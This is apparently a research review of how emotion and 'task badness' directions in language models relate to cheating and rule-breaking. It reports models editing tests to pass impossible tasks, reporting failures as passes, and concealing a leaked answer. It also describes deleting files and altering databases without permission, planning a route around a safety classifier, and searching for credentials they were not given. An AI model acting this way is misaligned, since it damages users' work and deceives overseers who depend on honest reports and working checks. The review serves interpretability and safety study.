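Steering mostly changed how long Qwen kept trying honest fixes. At strengths up to 0.25 in either direction, it still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy. In the unsteered runs that ended in cheating, Qwen first edited a test at a median of turn 45. With task badness reduced by 0.25, the median was turn 62, and in the honest runs Qwen kept submitting fixes until it reached the submission limit. It might have cheated in some of these runs if the limit had been higher. Submitting dozens of futile fixes was also not ideal, since the honest response was to say that the task could not be done. When the team added task badness, Qwen gave up on honest fixes sooner and wrote more about frustration and failure, unlike Claude, which stayed composed while cheating.

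General damage to the model did not cause the drop in cheating. At a strength of 0.25, Qwen's scores on four benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, instruction following and recognising unanswerable questions stayed within two points of normal. At 0.5, the model stopped cheating entirely, but it also reported failed tests as passed, so that result is not evidence of honesty.

#### Mood and task

How much of this effect is emotional? To find out, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built directions for 53 emotions and split task badness in two:

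task badness = mood part + task part

The mood part of the task badness direction is the part that some combination of the 53 emotion directions can reproduce. The task part is the remainder, which is perpendicular to all of them. As an invented example in three dimensions, suppose the emotion directions cover the first two dimensions and task badness is (3, 4, 12). The mood part is then (3, 4, 0) and the task part is (0, 0, 12). Their squared lengths, 25 and 144, add up to 169, the squared length of the whole.

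In Qwen, the mood part accounted for 34% of the squared length and the task part for 66%. In a space with several thousand dimensions, 53 directions would capture one or two per cent of a random vector's squared length. Stories without emotional wording had thus produced a direction with a substantial emotional component. The mood part was most similar to "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated", and most opposed to "content", "calm" and "peaceful".

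The team then scaled each part to the same length and subtracted it at a strength of 0.25. Subtracting the mood part cut cheating to 33%, and subtracting the task part cut it to 70%. The first result implies that a blend of unpleasant emotions matters more than desperation alone, since subtracting desperation left cheating at 64%. Subtracting the blend also moves the activations towards calm and contentment, which fits the finding that calm reduced cheating in Claude. The second result suggests that something outside the 53 emotions also contributes. The task part resembled a direction for impossible tasks (cosine similarity 0.57), but it is a remainder, so it may also contain material unrelated to tasks.

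Subtracting the mood part alone reduced cheating slightly more than subtracting the full task-badness direction did, but this does not show that mood explains the whole effect, because the mood-only test removed more mood. The mood part makes up √0.34, or about 0.58, of the full direction's length, so subtracting the full direction at 0.25 removes only about 0.15 of mood. The mood-only test removed 0.25, about 1.7 times as much. A fairer comparison would subtract the mood part at 0.15 and the task part at 0.20, the amounts removed with the full direction.

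The experiment also doesn't establish that the "mood" part represents mood. Desperate characters in stories tend to be in situations that are going badly, so this part may represent circumstances. In ordinary runs, both parts rose before Qwen cheated, as did directions for guilt and remorse. The mood part separated cheating from honest runs slightly better (0.80) than the task part (0.75).

#### Doses larger than life

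The natural rise before Qwen cheated was 2.3% of the length of the residual stream, about a tenth of the strongest steering dose that left the model unimpaired. On the second task, adding task badness at a strength of 0.125 raised cheating from 41% to 75%, multiplying the odds by about 4.3. If the effect on the log-odds is proportional to the dose, the natural rise of 0.023 would multiply the odds by roughly 1.3 and raise cheating from 41% to about 48%. By the same rough calculation, removing such a rise on the first task would lower cheating only from 97% to about 96%.

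Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues likewise conclude that natural variation in this direction probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering. They steered only one layer, which they say probably understates the role of a state present across many layers. Their estimate is still larger than what Kumar and colleagues found for trust, where steering by the natural difference had almost no effect.

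### Other models and other ways to cheat

The pattern was less clear in the other two models. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested GPT-OSS on solvable programming problems. The model could call a function that returned the answer, but it was not supposed to. After 23 failures on one problem, GPT-OSS reasoned, "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat". Task badness was high throughout the runs that cheated and did not rise before the cheating. It was just as high in the runs that failed honestly. In this model, the direction indicated that a task was going badly but did not predict whether the model would cheat. The team suggests that the models may differ because Qwen reasons at length between steps, while GPT-OSS mostly issues one command after another.

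Gemma solved all the problems of this kind that the team tried, so they tested it on ImpossibleBench and on an office task from *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents opportunities to cheat on assignments in fields from mathematics to office work. In the office task, a reviewer repeatedly rejects a document the model has written for a client. Each rejection shows where to find a competitor's version, and copying it counts as cheating. The table shows how often the two models cheated under task badness steering, with the strength in brackets.

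| Model and task | Larger amount subtracted | Smaller amount subtracted | No steering | Amount added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, forbidden function | 4.0% (0.10) | 11.1% (0.05) | 18.7% | 16.5% (0.05) |
| Gemma-4-31B, ImpossibleBench | 20% (0.12) | 31% (0.06) | 42% | 56% (0.06) |
| Gemma-4-31B, CheatBench | – | 32% (0.06) | 35% | 43% (0.06) |

One random direction cut cheating in GPT-OSS to 1 run in 146, a lower rate than task badness ever achieved, while another left the rate unchanged. The direction that cut cheating also tripled the length of the model's output, and GPT-OSS then solved 60% of the problems honestly. The model seems to have cheated less because it thought for longer. Under the rule the team set in advance, the reduction in GPT-OSS does not count as specific to the task badness direction.

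Gemma's results on ImpossibleBench are more convincing. Cheating rose and fell with the dose of task badness, while a matched random direction produced no significant change. Desperation had no effect at the smaller dose and lowered cheating to 28% at the larger one, so in Gemma, too, task badness affected cheating more than desperation did. Before the first edit, task badness was higher in runs where Gemma went on to cheat, although the difference was smaller than in Qwen.

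On CheatBench, neither task badness nor desperation had a statistically significant effect. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues note that the instructions did not explicitly forbid using the competitor's document, and that Gemma's reasoning gave no clear sign that it considered opening the file wrong. They suggest that task badness drives only deliberate cheating, where a model knowingly takes a forbidden route. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that pressure had little time to build, since most of the runs that cheated opened the file after at most one rejection. With 100 runs in each condition, the margin of error on a difference is also about 13 percentage points, so the data cannot rule out effects as large as those found on ImpossibleBench at the same strengths.

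### Failure without steering

Jhaveri and colleagues put pressure on an older model, Gemma 3 27B, through ordinary conversation. They gave it up to seven rejections of its answers, or the same number of neutral replies, and then a chance to misbehave. In the 72 scenarios, it could open a forbidden answer key, claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, agree with a false statement or quit. The model misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections. Nearly all of the increase came from the answer key, which the model opened 38 percentage points more often.

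The team had built the desperation and frustration probes from separate descriptions of setbacks, and both predicted this misbehaviour. They measured each probe on the reply just before the opportunity and adjusted for the number of rejections. An increase of one standard deviation in either probe multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. A language model's frustration ratings of the same replies did not predict misbehaviour. As when Claude cheated while sounding composed, the activations held information that was missing from the wording. However, the probe rose most in conversations with a distressed user, in which nobody had rejected the model's work, so a high reading is hardly specific to this misbehaviour.

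Steering did not reproduce the effect of rejection. Adding the desperation direction lowered misbehaviour from 45% to 41%, about as much as adding a random direction did. Jhaveri and colleagues used small doses and regard the result as weak evidence against a causal role for desperation. Gemma 3 27B was also one of the two models in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust effect of hidden valence, so it may be a poor model for testing whether desperation causes misbehaviour.

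Rejection also gives a model evidence that its honest attempts don't work, which a small added vector may not. A model with no emotion-like state could infer from seven rejections that the answer key was the only remaining way to succeed. The desperation probe might then predict cheating because it tracks the model's estimate of how hopeless the task is. One could test this by comparing a neutral statement that the model's method cannot succeed with harsh rejections that leave open whether it can. If cheating depended on the information and the probe's reading depended on the harshness, desperation would be a by-product rather than the cause of the cheating.

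## Why can calm make destructive actions more likely?

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards calm made it cheat less on impossible programming tasks. But steering an early version of Claude Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it delete or overwrite things without permission more often, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made it do so less often. Anthropic calls the Mythos Preview results "somewhat unexpected" in that model's system card.

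The experiments started from sessions inside Anthropic that used Claude Code, a tool that lets a model edit files and run commands. In some, the model had deleted files without being asked, overwritten another developer's work, or posted private credentials publicly. In others, a user asked a diagnostic question about a live database and the model changed the database. Such actions are hard to reverse, and the users had either not authorised them or had ruled them out. According to Anthropic, in all these cases the model met an obstacle and kept going when it should have stopped to ask.

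### Replaying the moment before the damage

Anthropic cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from that point, with and without steering. It then counted how many continuations contained a destructive command and how many contained a thinking block, where the model reasons before acting.

The model probably did not treat these sessions as tests. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in the model's activations in only seven of about 2,700 turns across 465 Claude Code transcripts. In its automated audits, where another model plays the user, 7.6% of turns showed such signs.

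Besides emotion directions, Anthropic steered the model with persona directions, which represent character traits. It finds these by comparing activations while the model acts out different personalities. The system card shows the effect sizes only in a chart, so the approximate values below come from *Inside Claude Mythos*, PaperAgent's article about the system card. Each value is the rate with the directions added minus the rate with them subtracted, in percentage points.

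| Directions | Examples | Thinking blocks | Destructive commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions | peaceful, relaxed | −2 | +4.5 |
| Unpleasant emotions | frustration, paranoia | +3 | −5 |
| Rigour | perfectionist, cautious, analytical | +3 | −5 |

These effects are small. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the system card, reports that 18–25% of continuations were destructive in a similar test of a later version of Mythos Preview. Around a rate of 25%, a change of 4.5 percentage points multiplies the odds of a destructive command by about 1.3, or slightly less if the earlier version's rate was higher. Desperation steering multiplied Sonnet 4.5's odds of cheating by about 44. The steering strengths may have differed, but these results don't suggest that calm makes a careful model reckless.

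The difference between the two rates also doesn't show whether the effect came from adding the vector or subtracting it. Adding "peaceful" may have encouraged destructive commands, or subtracting it may have discouraged them. The two operations don't always have opposite effects. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for credentials it had not been given. Subtracting an SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it do the task by ordinary means, while adding the feature made it refuse. Both reduced the search for credentials, so a chart of the difference, like the one for emotions, might have shown no effect.

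In later tests of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that steering with even meaningless directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, made misbehaviour somewhat more common. General damage of this kind is less of a concern here because it should push behaviour the same way whatever the emotion, and pleasant and unpleasant directions had opposite effects in Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic chose these groups of emotions from a large panel of candidates because their effects were reliable, so the result is more secure for those emotions than for pleasant and unpleasant emotions in general.

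#### The same pattern without steering

Anthropic also measured the directions in unsteered sessions. Pleasant emotions were more active before a destructive command than before a harmless thinking block in a similar session, while unpleasant emotions and rigour were less active. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another online summary, the chart shows that the difference for pleasant emotions rose from 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations over the five preceding actions, while the difference for unpleasant emotions and rigour fell to between −0.2 and −0.4.

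A difference of 0.6 leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups. If the readings in both follow bell curves of equal width, a random moment before a destructive command has a higher reading than a random moment from the other group about 66% of the time. The rise in task badness separated Qwen's cheating runs from its honest ones better, at 77%.

The comparison makes the result harder to interpret because the model went on to think in every harmless case, so the groups differ in whether the model paused as well as in whether it did damage. Pleasant emotions might be just as active before a harmless command that the model runs without pausing. If so, they would indicate that the model is about to act, but would be little help in predicting whether the action will be destructive. Comparing destructive and harmless commands that the model ran without thinking first would settle this.

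### Is deliberation the link?

Anthropic found that thinking generally made destructive actions less likely, apparently because it drew the model's attention to the risks. It suspects that pleasant emotions lead the model to act at once and that unpleasant ones lead it to stop and think, much as people in a bad mood tend to ruminate and feel less able to act. If so, frustration makes the model more likely to notice what a command would do to the user's files, without making it care more about them.

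The rigour directions support part of this. Peiris points out that "perfectionist" is a character trait and "paranoid" is an emotional state, but both directions led to more thinking and less destruction. The protective effect therefore doesn't require an unpleasant emotion. It may not depend on the unpleasant part of paranoia either, since a story about a paranoid character is also about someone who checks everything. Researchers could test this by removing the part of the paranoia direction that it shares with "cautious" and steering with the remainder.

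The published effect sizes suggest that the presence of a thinking block is not the whole link. Let *t* be the share of continuations with a thinking block, *a* the rate of destructive commands among them, and *b* the rate among the rest. Then

destructive rate = t × a + (1 − t) × b

If steering changed only how often the model thinks, *a* and *b* would stay the same, and the destructive rate would change by the change in *t* multiplied by (*a* − *b*). For example, if the model does damage in 10% of continuations with thinking and 30% without, a 2-point fall in thinking would add 0.4 points to the destructive rate. Even if the model never did damage with thinking and always did without it, the fall would add only 2 points, compared with PaperAgent's figure of 4.5.

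These values are rough readings from a chart, and the averages could hide large, opposing changes in different sessions. But if the values are about right, more than half of the effect of pleasant emotions on the model's actions must have come about in some other way. Calm might make the thinking shorter or less focused on risk, which would still fit a broader version of Anthropic's account. It might also make the model more likely to run a risky command regardless of what it wrote beforehand.

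To tell these apart, researchers would have to hold deliberation fixed while steering. Requiring a thinking block every time would be a start, but steering could still change what the model writes in it. A stricter experiment would have two stages:

1. The model writes its thinking under calm or frustrated steering, and the researchers save the text.
2. The model reads each saved text with steering off. The researchers then steer it towards calm or frustration only while it chooses its next command.

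This gives four combinations. If the destructive rate depends on which text the model read, the effect works through deliberation. If it depends on the steering in the second stage, emotion directions influence the choice directly. The model must reread the text without steering, because steering over a passage can leave a trace in the cache, as Berg and Kaiser found.

#### When thinking doesn't protect

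More thinking is not always safer, because a model can use its reasoning to hide a violation. In another session, Anthropic had told Mythos Preview not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. A search that was accidentally too broad returned the answer. The model submitted it without disclosing the leak, and reasoned that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic saw cover-ups like this only rarely, and only in early versions of the model.

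A model can also identify a problem while reasoning and still not avoid it, so counting its thinking blocks can overstate how careful it is. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's representations of being tested, misbehaviour increased. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often identified the relevant concern in its reasoning, but then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its final response.

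### Why would calm reduce cheating, then?

The two steering experiments might have had opposite results simply because they used different models. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed even during the post-training of Mythos Preview, so a direction could plausibly have opposite effects in two separate models. But there are signs of the same conflict within Mythos Preview. Without any steering, its desperation readings rose before some instances of reward hacking, while its readings for pleasant emotions rose before destructive commands. This isn't conclusive, because the evidence on reward hacking comes from selected transcripts. Running both steering experiments on one model would settle whether the difference between models explains the results.

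Differences in arousal don't explain the conflict either. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" are pleasant and low in arousal, while frustration and paranoia are unpleasant and high in arousal, so the destructive-action experiment can't separate the effects of pleasantness and arousal. The cheating experiment has the same problem because it compared calm with desperation. Whichever of the two matters, its effect must run in opposite directions in the two experiments. Adding joy, which is pleasant but high in arousal, and boredom, which is unpleasant but low in arousal, would at least show which one affects destructive actions.

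In one session, while Mythos Preview worked out how to give itself forbidden permissions, a tool that translates activations into words produced phrases such as "This is getting interesting!" That sounds like excitement, so low arousal is probably not necessary for a violation, although the tool can invent details. Peiris also cites Anthropic's finding that emotion readings on tasks the models prefer correlate with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence only at −0.14 to +0.22. Eager engagement in a task might therefore lead a model to disregard a warning as easily as calm does.

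The most plausible explanation is that the two kinds of violation happen for different reasons. A model about to delete someone's files can usually just ask first. It goes wrong by not pausing, so anything that makes it pause will help. On an impossible programming task, the model has already tried the honest approaches and failed. Thinking further can lead it to admit that it can't do the task, but can also lead it to take a shortcut, as happened with Sonnet 4.5.

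Post-training also seems to affect cheating and destructive actions differently. Anthropic had the base and post-trained versions of Mythos Preview continue the same transcripts. The post-trained version cheated on tasks more often but took destructive actions modestly less often. Emotion readings were mostly similar in the two versions, but rigour was higher after post-training. If an internal change explains the decline in destructive actions, it is more likely to be greater rigour than a more negative mood.

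#### Staying on course

A single mechanism could still produce both results if calm makes a model continue what it is doing and unpleasant states make it change course. On an impossible task, the model is making honest attempts, so continuing is harmless and changing course may mean cheating. This fits the results for Qwen, which kept submitting honest fixes for longer when Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted task badness. In the coding sessions, the model was about to do damage, and changing course meant stopping to think.

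The method Anthropic used would favour this pattern. Anthropic selected moments just before the model did something destructive, when anything that interrupts the model will seem to prevent harm. At an ordinary moment, the same interruption might do nothing, or might lead the model to abandon a safe approach for a risky one. The effect of this selection wasn't overwhelming, though, since the model repeated the damage in well under half of the continuations in the related test of the later version.

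Anthropic already has an evaluation that could distinguish between these explanations. It gives a model a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, with time pressure and no human to consult. The final version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of these cases, so the experiment would need an earlier version that does so more often. Steering towards calm should reduce destructive actions in this evaluation if pressure is what makes calm helpful, and increase them if calm always reduces deliberation.

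### Evidence from later Claude models

Later system cards include observations about emotions and misconduct, though the steering experiments on Opus 4.8 targeted awareness of being tested rather than emotions. While training Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used emotion probes to flag transcripts for review. A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a case of reward hacking, in which the model found the finished solution in a project's history, used it and did not mention this in its report. Nothing in the task forbade looking at the solution. In at least this case, an unpleasant state without much agitation accompanied a shortcut.

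A probe for "feeling resigned" flagged a long code-optimisation session. At the points where Mythos 5 decided to wind down, a tool that translates activations into words produced descriptions of tiredness and a growing risk of mistakes. This fits the idea that unpleasant states make a model stop. But these are individual cases from the transcripts with the highest readings, and they don't show how often boredom or resignation occurs without misconduct.

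A model that generally seems content is not necessarily more reckless. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model rated its situation about as positively as any earlier Claude model had, and was also the best behaved so far in the automated audit. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, had a mildly positive view of its circumstances and was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. These ratings come from interviews, and a model that describes itself as content may have different emotion readings during a coding task.

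## What do guilt and remorse representations do when a model breaks a rule or apologises?

A guilt representation could help a language model follow its rules by stopping it before a violation, or by prompting it to confess and repair the damage afterwards. Unpleasant directions such as frustration and paranoia made Claude Mythos Preview less destructive, but Anthropic does not say whether guilt was among the many directions it tested. Anthropic also describes a training session in which a guilt feature became active and the model went ahead anyway.

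### The files that the model could not delete

The model had to change some code, which involved deleting files. A bug in the training environment left it without a tool for deleting them, so it decided to empty them instead. While it considered this, an SAE feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

The model was planning an edit in a session with no overtly emotional content, such as a character confessing or an upset user, so the feature was probably not just responding to emotional words. The episode suggests that a pattern associated with human guilt can become active over something the model itself is about to do, and it is better evidence for this than a guilt reading taken from a story.

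It is less clear that the model was doing anything wrong. The task required deleting the files, and Anthropic counts the result as a valid solution. At most, the model broke an implied restriction, since a model without a deletion tool is perhaps not supposed to delete things. The model may have represented the missing tool as a prohibition, as Anthropic assumes. Or the feature may respond to something broader than wrongdoing, such as a workaround that someone might object to.

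The way Anthropic found the session also limits what we can learn from it. Anthropic sampled transcripts during training and flagged those in which a chosen feature reached the top 1% of values in a comparison set. It then had Claude group the flagged transcripts, and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Researchers read the most concerning of the rest. Roughly one transcript in a hundred would pass the threshold even if the model always behaved well. Anthropic does not report how often the guilt feature is active during good conduct, or how often the model breaks rules without it.

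This selection could also hide cases in which guilt stopped the model. If the feature became active and the model then stopped to ask the user, the transcript would contain nothing concerning, and the later steps would tend to remove it. The search would therefore turn up an example of guilt failing to stop the model even if guilt usually succeeds. Anthropic reports no steering experiments with the feature, so we don't know whether it made the model hesitate at all.

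Anthropic worries that rewarding the model for a valid solution in such an episode would train it to ignore a restriction that it represents as morally binding. The model could then start to ignore other instructions too. If the guilt feature does restrain the model, such rewards would gradually weaken that restraint.

### Recognising a violation without objecting to it

In the sessions that Anthropic describes, features for rule-breaking appear more often than features for guilt. In one session, a safety classifier blocked Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate while a "policy violation" feature was active. It then immediately planned a way round the block, with features for evasion and secrecy active.

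The tool that translates activations into words described the workaround as legitimate and as "the right call", which doesn't fit a guilty conscience. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The model wrote a clean script only after the external classifier had blocked its second attempt too.

Anthropic does not mention guilt among the features active in the rare cover-up cases, even though the model represented its actions as violations while taking them.

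Later models also seem to recognise misconduct while committing it. In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 about an image, but the conversation contained only a placeholder for it. The model gave a detailed description and showed no sign of confusion, while the tool's translations of its activations repeatedly described the model as making things up. Anthropic cautions that these translations show only what the model associates with its situation, not what it is reasoning about. With that caveat, Mythos 5 seems to have had the information it needed to stop when it invented the description.

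### Why did amplifying "unsafe code" make the model refuse?

The strongest hint that something like guilt can restrain a model comes from the session in which Mythos Preview searched for credentials it had not been given. Adding the "unsafe and risky code" feature made the model refuse, while subtracting it made the model use ordinary means without considering the risky method. The refusals appeared at steering strengths well below those needed to garble the model's output.

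Anthropic found the same pattern with other features for forbidden actions. In some settings, a moderate amount of the feature made the violation more common, and a larger amount made it rarer. Anthropic's explanation is that these features have a dual role. They represent the content of the action, which makes the model more likely to think of it, and they also carry a negative connotation, which makes the model less willing to do it. In symbols,

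violation rate = P(considers it) × P(goes ahead, if it considers it)

The invented figures below show how one feature could then have opposite effects at different strengths.

| Feature | Considers the violation | Goes ahead if it considers it | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Unchanged | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Added moderately | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Added strongly | 100% | 10% | 10% |

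Anthropic attributes the refusals at high strength to a "guilt/refusal circuit" that competes with the action and can override it. In interpretability research, a circuit usually means a set of components traced through the network, but Anthropic does not report tracing one here. It infers the circuit from the refusals and from comparing the unsafe-code feature with its emotion directions. The ten emotions most similar to the feature were all unpleasant and high in arousal, and the top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13.

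A similarity of 0.13 is small, though it is more than chance would normally produce in a space with thousands of dimensions. The two directions are about 83 degrees apart, where 90 degrees means no relation. Adding the feature at a strength of 0.1 would raise the "disgusted" reading by only 0.013 of the activation's length. If an emotion caused the refusals, later layers must have produced nearly all of it.

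The three emotions also do not match guilt. People mostly feel disgust or rage at what others do, and these reactions would fit someone reading another person's malicious code. Anthropic does not name the other seven emotions, so guilt could be one of them, but it would be no closer to the feature than disgust is.

The refusals can be explained without emotion. Developers train models to decline requests for dangerous code, so a strong enough signal that the code is dangerous could trigger a refusal directly, as a refusal direction does. Sun and colleagues found that the refusal direction in Llama has little to do with valence or arousal, which makes a separate mechanism plausible, although Llama is a much smaller model. To test this, researchers could amplify the unsafe-code feature while removing guilt and disgust from the later layers. If the model still refused as often, the refusals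 would not depend on either emotion.

### Guilt rises before Qwen cheats

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues measured guilt-like directions across many runs of the same kind of task, so their results don't rely on a single striking transcript. When they gave Qwen3.6-27B impossible programming tasks, activation along the "remorseful", "guilty" and "ashamed" directions tended to rise before the model first edited the tests. These rises separated cheating runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74.

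The AUROC is the share of all pairings of a cheating run with an honest run in which the cheating run had the larger rise in guilt. With 48 runs of each kind there are 2,304 pairs, so a value of 0.72 means that the cheating run had the larger rise in about 1,660 of them. A direction unrelated to cheating would score about 0.5. With this many runs, the margin of error on each value is about 0.1, so all three directions clearly do better than chance, but there are too few runs to rank them against each other.

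Qwen showed more guilt in the runs where it cheated than in the runs where it stayed honest. We might expect the reverse if anticipated guilt deterred cheating, but this result doesn't show that guilt had no deterrent effect, much less that it encouraged cheating. Greater pressure to cheat could have increased both guilt and cheating, even if guilt made cheating less likely than it would otherwise have been.

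#### Three readings

The guilt direction may represent that a forbidden option is under consideration, much as the "policy violation" feature did in Mythos Preview. This would explain why it rises just before the edit, when Qwen starts to consider changing files it was told not to touch. If so, it should rise little or not at all in honest runs where the model never considered cheating, but Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues do not separate these from the other honest runs. They also do not report what happened to guilt after the edit, which matters because guilt in people usually outlasts the offence. Task badness fell almost to normal once Qwen had cheated. If guilt did the same while the tests were still altered, it would give the model little reason to admit what it had done.

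Guilt might instead restrain cheating, but too weakly to prevent it. In that case, removing it should make Qwen cheat more. The study includes no result for subtracting guilt alone, but one of its experiments comes fairly close. The mood part of task badness has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or slightly more with "ashamed", so subtracting it at a strength of 0.25 also lowers the reading for shame by roughly 0.13 of the activation's length. Cheating fell from 97% to 33%, whereas it should have risen somewhat if shame were a strong restraint. However, the same subtraction lowered the reading for desperation by a similar amount, and this may have outweighed the effect of reducing shame.

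The remaining possibility is that guilt rose only because unpleasant emotions rose in general. "Ashamed" is among the emotions most similar to the mood part, which is unsurprising because characters who keep failing at something are often ashamed, even if they have broken no rule. The mood part also predicted cheating at least as well as the guilt-like directions did, and it ranked first among the 62 directions the team compared.

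For Qwen, general distress is the simplest explanation, because it accounts for all these figures without assuming that guilt has a separate effect. It fits the emptied files less well. There the model had met one obstacle, not dozens of failures, and the feature came from an SAE, which separates patterns that a direction built from stories would blend together. That feature seems more likely to reflect recognition of a possible violation. Neither case gives positive evidence that guilt representations hold a model back from breaking rules.

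Researchers could test the distress explanation with the kind of data Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues already have. They would remove from the guilt direction everything it shares with desperation, frustration and sadness, then check whether the remainder still rises before cheating. If the remainder still separated runs with cheating from runs without it, it would be worth steering the model with it. Otherwise, the guilt direction would add nothing beyond distress.

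### "Sorry" in the transcript of 847 failed calls

Guilt might matter more after a violation than before it, by prompting the model to apologise and make amends. In the transcript where Mythos Preview's tool returned no output 847 times, the reading for a "sorry" direction rose through the last part, as the model drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer the question.

The rise in the "sorry" reading may reflect only the text the model was writing. A model composing an apology writes the words of someone who is sorry, much like the stories Anthropic used to build the direction. The reading would presumably rise in the same way if a user asked for help with a letter of apology to a landlord. The published curve averages over 2,000 tokens, so it can't show whether the reading rose before the first apologetic word or only with it. Models also commonly introduce refusals with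 "sorry", and this apology was for something the model could not do.

The timing fits remorse rather badly. The broken tool was not the model's fault, so if the model had anything to regret, it was the workarounds it had tried earlier in the transcript. The reported rise in "sorry" came with the apology, not with those attempts. It would be more informative to measure "sorry" just before the final message in many runs, and compare runs that end in an honest admission with runs that end in a false claim of success. The final message would not have been written yet, so its wording could not explain a difference.

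Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview's emotion readings changed during one kind of mistake, before any apology. In about 0.01% of training transcripts, the model wrote a different word or number from the intended one, tried to correct it and made the same slip again, sometimes many times. Anthropic averaged the emotion readings over 40 examples. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply at the first wrong answer, stayed high while the errors continued and returned to normal when the model recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse.

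This state begins with an error and ends with its correction, which is roughly the pattern one would want from guilt. But the most prominent emotions were closer to annoyance than to remorse. Guilt may also have risen by a smaller amount, since Anthropic names only the most prominent emotions. The slips also harmed nobody. Still, they suggest that a model can keep trying to correct itself without anything that looks much like remorse.

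### Apologising and paying

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) compared apologising with making amends by giving models a chance to back up an apology with a payment. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives none and the other receives 10.

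Each trial had three steps.

1. The researchers told two copies of the same model what had supposedly happened in the last round.
2. Each copy decided whether to apologise. In the second experiment, a copy that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points.
3. Each copy saw what the other had done and chose its next move.

The table shows what the models did in the second experiment when the researchers told them that they had defected against a partner who cooperated.

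| Model | Apologised | Also paid | Average payment, when it paid | Cooperated next, after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 100% |

All four models apologised every time, so counting apologies would not distinguish them. But Mistral paid every time, while Gemini paid only about a quarter of the time. Claude usually defected again after paying, so payment did not guarantee better conduct. Gemini, however, cooperated 99% of the time after apologising for a defection of this kind in the first experiment, where payment was not an option. Apologies, payment and later behaviour are therefore separate measures.

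Not paying does not always mean failing to make amends. A payment of 5 points would split the 10 penalty points equally, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini came close to that when they paid. When both players had defected, their penalties were already equal. Only Mistral paid in that case, and because its partner was another copy of Mistral in the same position, the two payments probably largely cancelled out.

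Whether a model apologised did not always depend on whether it was responsible, either. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after their own defection and rarely after their partner's. But in the first experiment, when the models had no information about earlier rounds, Mistral apologised in all 30 trials in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected. Both players then defected in each of those trials. When the models had a history, Claude apologised for its own defection about 70% of the time if both players had apologised in the round before, but only 23% of the time if Claude alone had. Claude's apologies seem to have depended at least as much on whether the other player apologised too as on Claude's own defection, though remorse should depend mainly on what one has done.

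Whether an apology predicted more or less cooperation also varied. After defecting against a cooperator, Claude cooperated in 73% of trials with an apology and 41% without. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated in 49% of trials with an apology and 94% without. Ufeoshi and colleagues stress that these are associations, because the experiment did not control when the models apologised.

The game differs considerably from real rule-breaking. Defecting is a permitted move, and the models didn't choose it, because the researchers assigned the last round's outcome. The payments affected no later score, so the models gave up little by being generous. Nobody measured activations, so the results don't show whether a guilt representation was active when a model paid. They do show that an experiment on guilt would need to measure more than apologies.

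#### More apologies without any guilt

Steering can multiply a model's apologies without using guilt. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B as it played a buyer haggling over second-hand goods with a Mistral model as the seller. They built the steering direction from at least eleven cooperative counter-offers and as many uncooperative ones. The cooperative example that served as the template expressed understanding of the seller's price and suggested meeting at $70, but contained no apology.

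Steering raised the share of the buyer's messages containing an apology from 8% to 31% in single replies and from 10% to 36% in longer exchanges, although the buyer had nothing to apologise for. Thanks, hedges and indirect requests also became more common, and blunt language became rarer, so the apologies seem to have been part of a more polite style. Without steering, prompting the model to be a polite and skilful negotiator produced apologies in 18% of single replies.

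The outcomes changed much less than the wording. The share of negotiations that ended in agreement did not change significantly in either setting. In single replies, the price moved slightly in the buyer's favour, from 0.3% above the price in the original dialogue to 0.5% below it. In longer exchanges, the price change was not significant. So if steering with a guilt direction tripled a model's apologies, the increase could come from politeness alone. The direction from Chebrolu and colleagues would be a useful comparison in such a study because it makes a model courteous without making it guilty.

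### What a direct test would need

No published experiment seems to have steered a model with a guilt direction and measured whether it breaks fewer rules or repairs more damage. The closest work is probably by Tagliabue and colleagues, who found that pain and sadness made a model far more willing to delete a user's files, while fear did not. Unpleasant emotions evidently differ in their effects, so we can't infer from these results what guilt would do.

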